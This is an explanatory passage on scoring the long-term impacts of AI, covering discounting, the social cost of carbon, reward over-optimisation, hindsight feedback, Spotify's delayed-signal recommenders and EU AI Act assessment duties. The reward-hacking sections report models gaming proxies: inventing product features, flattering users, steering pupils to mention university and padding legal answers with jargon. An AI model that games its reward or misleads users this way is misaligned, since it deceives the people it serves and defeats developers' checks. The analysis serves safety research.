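Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome under each possible response, for example a 40% chance of harm without a redesign and no chance with it. The announcement then doesn't affect whether the forecast is right, as long as it influences the outcome only through the seller's decision. Impact forecasts already take this form because they compare deploying a system with not deploying it. But the question needs careful wording. A forecaster asked about deaths "if there is a mask mandate" may give a high number because governments impose mandates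 when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same.

Conditional forecasts are scored only for the option the board chooses, so forecasters can still improve their scores by steering the board towards the more predictable option. An analyst who knows the old software well might understate the tutor's benefits, and nobody would discover the error if the board kept the software. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proves that scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive. Its experiments used only a toy environment.

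### How weights and discount rates drive the score

Suppose one tutor is predicted to raise later earnings by 0.03 SD and lower well-being by 0.02 SD, while a rival is predicted to raise both by 0.01 SD. If earnings count for 80% of the score and well-being for 20%, the first tutor wins by 0.020 to 0.010. If each counts for half, the rival wins by 0.010 to 0.005 on the same predictions.

The discount rate determines how much weight an amount gets based on when it arrives. At a yearly rate r, an amount D that arrives in n years has a present value of D/(1 + r)ⁿ.

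| When a $1 million harm occurs | Value today at 2% | Value today at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | $372,000 | $87,000 |
| In 100 years | $138,000 | $7,600 |
| In 200 years | $19,000 | $58 |

A deployment that brings $200,000 of benefits now and causes $1 million of harm in 50 years is a net loss of $172,000 at an annual discount rate of 2% and a net gain of $113,000 at 5%.

Economists often calculate the discount rate with the formula r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is how much less a benefit counts only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used values that give about 1.4%, because he thought it wrong to care less about people for being born later. William Nordhaus chose values that match market returns, which gave about 5.5%.

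Under this formula, someone who expects AI to make the world rich will give its distant financial harms very little weight. With Nordhaus's values (ρ = 1.5%, η = 2), raising expected growth from 2% to 4% raises the discount rate from 5.5% to 9.5%, and the present value of the million-dollar harm in 50 years falls to about $11,000. Discounting this heavily makes sense only if the people harmed also share in the wealth.

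Uncertainty about the discount rate gives more weight to the distant future. If 2% and 5% are equally likely, the average present value of a $1 million harm 50 years away is about $229,000, the same as discounting at 3.0%. At 200 years the equivalent rate is only 2.4%, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average.

### The social cost of carbon

Governments have already tried to put one number on effects that last for centuries. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate it in four steps:

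1. Project population, income and emissions, often to the year 2300.
2. Use a climate model to predict temperatures and sea levels, once with the projected emissions and once with a small extra amount in one year.
3. Convert both climates into damage to health, farming, property and so on.
4. Discount each year's difference in damage to the present, add up the results and divide by the extra tonnes.

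The result is an impact estimate because it compares the world with and without the emission. Official US figures have varied widely. The figures below are central values or ranges per tonne, in dollars from slightly different years.

| Year | Official value | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Worldwide damage, 3% discount rate |
| 2017 | about $1 to $7 | Damage within the United States only, 7% and 3% |
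| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide damage, 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | Worldwide damage, 2%, newer climate and damage research |

In 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using such figures except where a law requires them.

Science explains only part of these changes. The fall in 2017 came mainly from ignoring damage abroad and adding a higher discount rate. In a 2022 study by Kevin Rennert and colleagues, an updated model gave $80 at the old 3% rate and $185 at 2%, so the discount rate accounted for more of the later rise than new research did. Even with the rate fixed at 2%, their range ran from $44 to $413.

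The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the models behind these figures are close to useless for policy. He objected that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, that their formulas for damage at high temperatures have little basis in theory or data, and that the models are almost no help in assessing catastrophe, which may matter most. He also thought the models' precision misleads people about how much anyone knows. Pindyck does think emissions are costly, and he later surveyed experts about the chance of extreme losses. From their answers he derived values of $200 or more, or $80 to $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the confident experts.

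Defenders such as Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock reply that agencies must decide on rules that affect emissions anyway, and that having no estimate usually means treating the damage as zero. A federal appeals court rejected that approach in a 2007 fuel-economy case. The models' assumptions are also explicit, so critics can replace a bad damage formula, whereas an expert's overall judgement is harder to examine piece by piece. Researchers have since based more of the damage estimates on data, such as deaths during heatwaves.

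The figure is good evidence that the damage is well above zero, but it gives little basis for choosing between $50 and $200. Analysts can still disagree about whether a policy does good or harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that repealing greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles will save Americans money, while Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

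An equivalent figure for AI would be much less certain. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and physicists understand that effect well. The effect of an AI tutor varies between schools and changes with each update, and nobody has a tested model linking that effect to society in 2047.

### How far raters of companies disagree

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance mostly describe the present, so they should be easier to produce than scores for distant effects. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six leading raters in a 2022 paper. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.54 overall and about 0.42 for social performance alone. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9, partly because the agencies all predict the same checkable event, a failure to repay.

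Raters disagreed about companies mostly because they measured the same topics differently, which explained 56% of the disagreement. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Raters also included different topics, which explained 38%, and weighted topics differently, which explained 6%. Those who liked a company overall also tended to score it higher on individual topics.

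If the school board commissions two impact scores for the tutor, agreeing on the weights beforehand will probably not make the scores match. The board would also have to specify how to measure each outcome, including which questionnaire to use for well-being.

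## Training AI systems on long-term impact scores

The developer of an AI tutor could use an impact score millions of times to train the system, whereas a school board choosing a tutor would use it once.

Chatbots learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal rates each answer, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The signals and their weights shape how the trained model behaves.

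In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a sample of answers in pairs, and a second AI model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then rates the millions of answers that people can't rate by hand. An impact score would work in much the same way, but it would predict an answer's long-term effects instead of people's preferences. For example, the reward for explaining fractions in a certain way might be the predicted effect of that explanation on the pupil's earnings at age thirty-two.

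### Why the real outcome can't be the reward

The true reward for the tutor's work in 2027 would not be known until 2047. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and learning how the 2027 version should have explained fractions will be of little use.

Even a developer who was willing to wait would have to work out which answers contributed to the outcome, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a pupil gets 20 answers from the tutor on each of 180 school days for three years, and these 10,800 answers together raise the pupil's earnings by $1,200 a year. The average answer then adds 11 cents a year. With a standard deviation in earnings of $40,000, the usual sample-size formula gives about two trillion pupils per group to detect the effect of one average answer.

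*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a smaller version of this problem at Spotify. It compares judging one recommendation by months of app use to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. The paper adds that the value of an action can depend on what the system does later. Suggesting a new podcast may be worthwhile only if the app recommends it again, just as a lesson on fractions may help only if the tutor returns to fractions in the spring.

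The developer could instead give different versions of the tutor to different pupils and reward each version as a whole. The effects might then be large enough to measure, but the developer would wait twenty years for one noisy rating per version, and reinforcement learning needs a great many ratings.

Training therefore has to use a prediction of the long-term impact instead of the impact itself. The prediction could come from a surrogate index or from an AI model like those that now forecast trial results fairly well. In either case, training strengthens behaviour whose benefits the predictor overestimates, just as it strengthens behaviour that does good.

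One way to improve the predictor is to train it on past events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing this on a large scale but describes three obstacles. First, outcomes are noisy and similar events are rare, so a forecaster who sensibly gives an event a 10% chance gets a bad score whenever it happens. Second, the model's training data may already contain the answers to questions about the past. Third, simple questions can reward a lucky guess as much as good reasoning. The second obstacle is especially serious for twenty-year forecasts. A question from 2006 about 2026 now has an answer, but any current model has been trained on text about most of the years in between.

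### Choosing the best of a hundred

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This can happen even when a score is unbiased.

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of the tutor. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer can't see these effects, only a score for each version, which equals the true effect plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the scores is 1² + 3² = 10, so their standard deviation is about 3.16. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore has an average score of

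2.51 × 3.16 = 7.9.

To find its true effect, the developer can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In this case it says that the true effect is, on average, the score multiplied by the true effects' share of the variance:

7.9 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.8.

If one unit is worth $1,000 a year to each pupil, the developer expects the winning version to add $7,900 a year per pupil, but it adds only about $800. The winning version also has roughly a one-in-five chance of being worse than the average version.

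| Versions compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true effect | Average effect of the truly best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

The fraction 1/(1 + 9) is also the weight used to shrink a noisy estimate towards its prior. Shrinking the scores would give the developer realistic expectations. But if every score is equally noisy, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the developer would still choose the same version.

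### When searching harder stops helping

In the table, a wider search always finds a better tutor, but it also increases the gap between the predicted effect and the true effect. This pattern depends on the noise being normally distributed and independent of the true effect.

Suppose one version in a hundred triggers a fault in the predictor that adds 50 points to its score. In a batch of 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one version triggers the fault, and a version that does will win almost regardless of how good it is. If only one version triggers it, the winner's true effect averages zero, no better than picking a version at random.

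Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true effects, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain at all, because a very high score almost always results from a very large error. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the true effects have no upper limit, harder selection keeps improving the true effect.

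Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalising a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large if the trained model often gives answers that the original rarely gave. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. If a bizarre answer scored a million, a model that gave it once in a thousand replies would raise its average score by about 1,000 while leaving 99.9% of its replies unchanged.

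Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of true quality, and that future reward signals could well have heavier tails.

#### Errors that training can find

In the calculation, the developer picked from a fixed set of versions whose scoring errors were random. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model repeatedly in whatever direction raises the score, so if the predictor consistently overrates some behaviour, training can produce that behaviour in every conversation.

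For example, a predictor might learn from old records that pupils who talk about going to university earn more later in life. An AI tutor could then raise its score by getting pupils to mention university, which does not improve their mathematics. This error raises the score every time, unlike random noise, which would raise the scores of some conversations and lower others. The tutor need not intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

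*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model has three possible answers, with acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time, but a spurious feature gives the worst answer the highest score. Someone checking the model's ordinary output would find that better answers tend to score higher and might conclude that the score works. As optimisation for the score becomes stronger, the model gives the worst answer more often, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 towards 0.4.

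*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI does worse than one that acts at random if its objective judges it only by outcomes, as an impact score does. An AI acting at random is too incompetent to change much, but a capable one can bring about a vast range of outcomes. Most of these are far worse than the present world, and a slightly wrong score is likely to lead the AI to one of them. Specifying a safe score would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, but limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

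This conclusion holds only if the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. People who are less worried can reasonably expect this to continue. But designers have to notice a problem before they can fix it, and a score for effects in 2047 could be wrong for years before anyone could compare it with outcomes.

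### Over-optimisation in experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a model optimises an imperfect one. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

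With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell. When they kept the best of n answers, the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. R reaches its peak at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value by d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The decline shows that something worse than independent normal noise was at work, since that kind of noise would have let the true reward keep rising. Larger reward models and more data generally gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

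*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and says it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

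Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that the amount of data limits how much optimisation can achieve. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. The limit also rises very slowly with more data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again stood in for people.

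Far less data would be available to train an impact score for the tutor. Each training comparison would need two teaching methods with measured effects on students' earnings at age thirty-two, and hardly any such pairs exist.

Training on a proxy reward can make a model much less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training while its proxy reward rose. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work.

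### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

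OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

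OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a step towards an impact score, but satisfaction isn't the same as benefit, since a pupil may stay happy for years with a tutor that does their homework.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

A possible remedy is to ask people for feedback only after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which simulates the consequences instead of waiting for them.

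In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Another AI model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared the chatbot's service with an alternative. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer gave this feedback straight after the conversation. In RLHS, it first found out whether the product met the requirement. Each method used 10,000 comparisons for training.

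Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. During training with immediate feedback, the customers' ratings rose while this score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both the ratings and the score rose.

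The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the customer's result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that relied on immediate ratings would have missed the difference, as the first row shows. Training on simulated shopping also had some effect on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, the hindsight model averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 0.44 for the original model.

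Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to using a score that the chatbot can't raise with false claims. Customers who rate a conversation straight away have to guess whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot's words affect that guess. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, and the researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate.

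That removes a reason to mislead the customer, but training on an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. If a simulator overestimated how long expensive televisions last, training would favour a chatbot that recommended them, even if it did so honestly. The simulator in the experiment could look up whether a product met the requirement, but nobody can look up how a lesson in 2027 will affect earnings in 2047. Liang and colleagues accept that complex consequences over long periods will need more elaborate simulations.

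### Recommenders trained on delayed signals and surveys

Recommendation systems provide the best evidence that training on real delayed outcomes can work. Spotify used to choose the podcast for a banner on its home screen by the chance that the user would start listening. Maystre and colleagues replaced this with a score for lasting interest:

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of return in the next 60).

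A podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected return listen scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20. Another with a 6% chance and six expected return listens scores 0.06 × (1 + 6) = 0.42, so it gets the banner even though fewer people will try it.

In a randomised experiment across twelve markets, each user got one show recommendation and was followed for 60 days. The comparison included only users for whom the tested methods had not all picked the same show. The new method led to 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show and 32% more days with a listen than the old one, despite fewer first listens. A larger experiment also found improvements in overall app use.

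Maystre and colleagues made it easier to work out how much a recommendation affected long-term listening by counting only how much people listened to the recommended show. Users who didn't see a recommendation rarely found the show by themselves, so nearly all of a discovery could be attributed to the recommendation. In one illustrative test, this and other simplifications cut the amount of data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method. By contrast, a pupil's later earnings have no such obvious link to a particular lesson.

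Waiting 60 days is a problem for new podcasts, which have no history. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify updates its prediction each day as listeners return or drop away. The predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations using Spotify's data, a system that looked only at whether people came back on the second day did much worse. Spotify adopted the method after a two-month experiment. The method works because Spotify has complete 60-day records for many older podcasts, which show how listening in the first ten days usually relates to listening over the full 60. Without those records to set its starting assumptions, the method did about as badly as one that waited for the full 60 days.

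Other companies train on what people say in surveys instead of what they click. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that adding questionnaire answers to the training improved retention, watch time and explicit feedback over the existing system in a seven-day experiment on a short-video platform. Seven days is too short to tell whether users remained more satisfied. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on an earlier industry workshop about such signals, with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. The participants thought the signals had much unrealised potential for platforms and society, but were limited by data quality, data quantity and difficult trade-offs.

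Delayed signals can also become poor predictors once a system optimises them. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well. Spotify's target, sixty days of listening, still measures engagement rather than benefit to listeners.

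### The case for using impact scores anyway

A developer who rejects impact scores and trains on immediate approval is still guessing about the long run, by assuming that the answers people like now will also serve them well later. In the shopping experiment, that assumption failed as soon as customers learned what they had bought. An explicit impact score at least lets critics examine the developer's assumption about the long run and replace it.

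A poor score can also be much better than none. In the calculation above, nine-tenths of the variation in scores was noise, yet selecting on them still captured about a third of the best possible gain. If the tutor served 50 million pupils, an improvement of that size would matter a lot. Leaving out the long-term effects means counting them as zero, as it does with climate damage.

User approval is not a neutral training target either, but its errors are usually easier to find than those of long-term impact scores. OpenAI noticed its model's sycophancy within days because anyone could read the flattery, whereas if an AI tutor slightly weakened pupils' persistence, the harm could go undetected until they were adults. Approval also leaves some of the judgement to users. A tutor that maximised predicted earnings might steer a pupil who loves music towards accountancy, though neither the pupil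 nor the parents would have chosen earnings as the aim.

Spotify's results and the shopping experiment make a fairly strong case for training on predicted consequences that appear within weeks or months. They do not support extending this to twenty years, because the researchers in both studies could check the predictions against what happened.

### Comparing the safeguards

Shortening the horizon is the most effective of the available safeguards because it lets the developer train on real outcomes again. The developer could reward the tutor for how well pupils do a month later on a test without AI. In the Turkish school experiment, such a test would have counted against the ordinary chatbot, which raised practice marks but lowered exam marks. A shorter horizon still misses slower effects, such as those of Facebook's lower-quality feed, which still looked better after a month and looked worse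 only later.

Using several measures helps if their errors differ. If the developer in the calculation averaged four scores for each version, each as noisy as the original and with independent errors, the winner's true effect would rise from 0.8 to 1.4. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would reach only about 1.0, and the correlation could be higher still if all four predictors were trained on the same past school records. A more cautious developer can also lower a score when the predictors disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining reward models and making pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation.

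Limiting optimisation means stopping while the true reward is still rising. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true reward for a given amount of drift from the original model. They knew where to stop because they could measure the true reward, which a developer training for outcomes in 2047 can't do. Developers can also cap the score, which prevents the extreme errors that Kwa and colleagues describe but hides any exceptional benefit.

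Fresh human checks can catch problems that the score misses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system with human judgements that weren't used in training and with prompts designed to make it fail. Teachers reading the tutor's conversations would soon notice if it kept asking about university. But they can't predict the pupils' earnings in 2047 any better than anyone else, so these checks are better at catching strange behaviour than plausible mistakes. The results also have to influence the decision to release a system. OpenAI released the update even though its testers had raised doubts.

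The most cautious choice is to keep the impact score out of training and use it only to evaluate finished versions. The tutor then cannot learn the predictor's weaknesses. But the developer still selects on the score if it tests ten versions and releases the one that scores highest. In the earlier calculation, that version would score 4.9 but have an actual impact of 0.5. The developer can avoid most of this problem by investigating versions with low scores and choosing among the others on different grounds.

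## Using impact estimates to decide whether and how to deploy

Even if a developer doesn't use impact scores in training, someone still has to judge whether the finished system's effects are acceptable before releasing or buying it. Laws and voluntary codes increasingly require organisations to put this judgement in writing, but they seldom require a numerical estimate and almost never require a later check on whether the prediction came true.

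### What European rules require

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk AI systems. The duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them, and explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. It must then send the results to a national authority.

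This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it from August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps updated, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

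An AI tutor that grades pupils and uses the results to steer their lessons would probably count as high-risk under the Act. If the school district were in the EU and introduced the tutor in September 2027, it would do so three months before the duty took effect. The Act generally exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, but older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

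Article 27 does not specify how far ahead an assessment must look for harms. A school must state how long it will use the tutor, but it could comply with an assessment that ignored everything after graduation. The school must update the assessment if the facts change, but nobody has to compare the predicted harms with what happened.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and can show compliance by following a code that the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes as voluntary. The code's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drew up, includes several forecasting duties. Developers sort large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. They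 must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions.

Before releasing a model, they must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", which can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

| Duty | Horizon | Number required? | Later check of the prediction? |
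|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights assessment | None set | No | No, only updates when facts change |
| When the next risk tier will arrive | Open | Yes, such as a range of dates | Monitoring informs new estimates, but nobody has to grade old ones |
| Probability and severity of harm | None set, though a yearly review looks 12 months ahead | No | Monitoring and incidents can lead to a new estimate, without a grade for the old one |
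| How the developer's next models may differ | Six months for development plans | No | No |

The code mentions past accuracy once, when it requires developers to leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That accuracy would be a good basis for a margin if anyone had measured it, but the code doesn't require developers to track it.

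### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Developers set out their tiers, tests and responses in a safety framework. A sample framework that METR (2025) published for them follows the code closely. The developer compares its risk results with the tiers and decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model.

The code also requires developers to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case, and have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. Developers must list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which might include users finding a reliable way around a safeguard. Those conditions are easier to check than the overall claim of safety, because an outsider can see whether one has occurred.

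A typical safety case argues that a model can't give a novice much help with a weapon, or that its safeguards will stop it from doing so. Tests can check such claims within weeks. Claims about how the model will affect schooling or jobs over twenty years would need different evidence, and safety frameworks mostly leave them out.

Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer take more risk than it otherwise could if a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of the general-purpose AI code of practice to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. To apply the clause, a developer has to forecast how much harm its own system would add. If a rival's model already helps people write malware,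 a second one may add little. But if every developer reasons this way, the combined risk can be large even when each developer correctly reports that it adds only a small amount.

### Why a list of harms is not an estimate

Most assessments begin with a list of possible harms, and a language model can write one in seconds. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) tested four models on this task. They gave each model 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and had it write one harm for each. They then rated the models' answers and compared their topics with those of the harms in the articles.

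The researchers rated 99% of GPT-4's answers "very plausible", but GPT-4 missed some topics almost entirely. Problems in governing AI made up 7.2% of the harms in the news and 0.8% of those GPT-4 named. It named no harms related to the safety of self-driving cars and drones or to telling AI-generated content from real content. Economic harms made up 25% of its answers, compared with 10% of the harms in the news. Two models that the researchers had trained further on news reports covered every topic, although 9% and 15% of their answers weren't harms.

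These models are old, and each generated only one harm per technology, so a current model that generated fifty would probably miss fewer harms. News coverage is also an imperfect standard, since journalists have their own reasons for choosing stories.

Even a complete list would not show which harms are likely. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted a harm as plausible if one could reasonably conclude that it might happen, so a one-in-ten harm and a one-in-a-million harm can both count as plausible. One harm GPT-4 generated was hackers gaining access to people's thoughts through a brain implant. That possibility is worth considering, but a regulator would also need to know how likely it is before deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

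Adding detail to a predicted harm can make it seem more likely when it is less likely. "The tutor weakens study habits and pupils then fail algebra" can't be more probable than "the tutor weakens study habits", because the first includes the second. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge the more detailed of two stories to be more probable. The researchers' ratings were higher for answers that explained a harm more fully. Fuller explanations help people understand a harm but not judge how likely it is.

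Records of past incidents are more useful for listing possible harms than for estimating how likely they are. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. A school considering an AI tutor should therefore consider its effects on teachers and on pupils who don't use it. But these records can't be used to estimate the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many uses caused no harm.

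To turn a listed harm into an estimate, the school has to make it specific enough to check and add a probability. "Pupils may become dependent on the tutor" could become "there is a 30% chance that, after one year, the failure rate in an exam without AI will be at least two percentage points higher than with the existing software". The school can get the 30% figure from an AI model, but someone still has to hold the exam to find out whether the failure rate is that much higher.

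### Fields that went back and checked

Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to publish predictions of how major projects will affect the environment, and many countries have copied the system. In 1984 Ronald Bisset audited 791 such predictions for four British developments. He could check only 77 of them, and judged 57 of those (74%) to be probably accurate.

In 1987, Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 predictions from 29 American assessments. Fewer than 30% were clearly close to what happened, but few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were vague.

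Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit in Australia covered only testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% means that the predicted and actual impacts matched. Accuracy averaged 53% when the impact was no worse than predicted, but only 33% when it was worse. The predictions were therefore less accurate on average when they underestimated the impact, which is the error a safety margin is supposed to cover.

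Economists have done similar audits of regulations. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. For many rules, predictions of unit cost, such as the cost per tonne of pollution removed, were more accurate and less biased. Much of the error in total costs came from misjudging how large a rule's effect would be. A rule that removes half as much pollution as expected may cost half as much, but it will also do less good.

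Errors in predicted costs and benefits can partly cancel out in the ratio of benefits to costs. The US Office of Management and Budget looked at 47 rules in 2005 and found that agencies had predicted this ratio roughly correctly for 11. The prediction was too high for 22 rules and too low for 14, so agencies tended to be optimistic about their own rules. Harrington later studied 61 rules and found no clear bias in either direction.

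None of these samples was random, because researchers can audit a prediction only if it was precise enough to check and somebody kept measuring the outcome. The audits mostly covered fairly direct effects, such as pollution and compliance costs, over a few years. Predictions of how an AI tutor will change people's adult lives are unlikely to be more accurate.

### Developers who score their own products

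Developers publish little that anyone could audit. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They graded how much detail these gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and data labelers' working conditions. Scores ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

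The method probably explains part of that gap. The researchers searched for outside work on each topic, so they mostly found studies with something to report, but they gave a developer a zero for every topic it left out. The grades also measure detail rather than whether the evaluation was sound.

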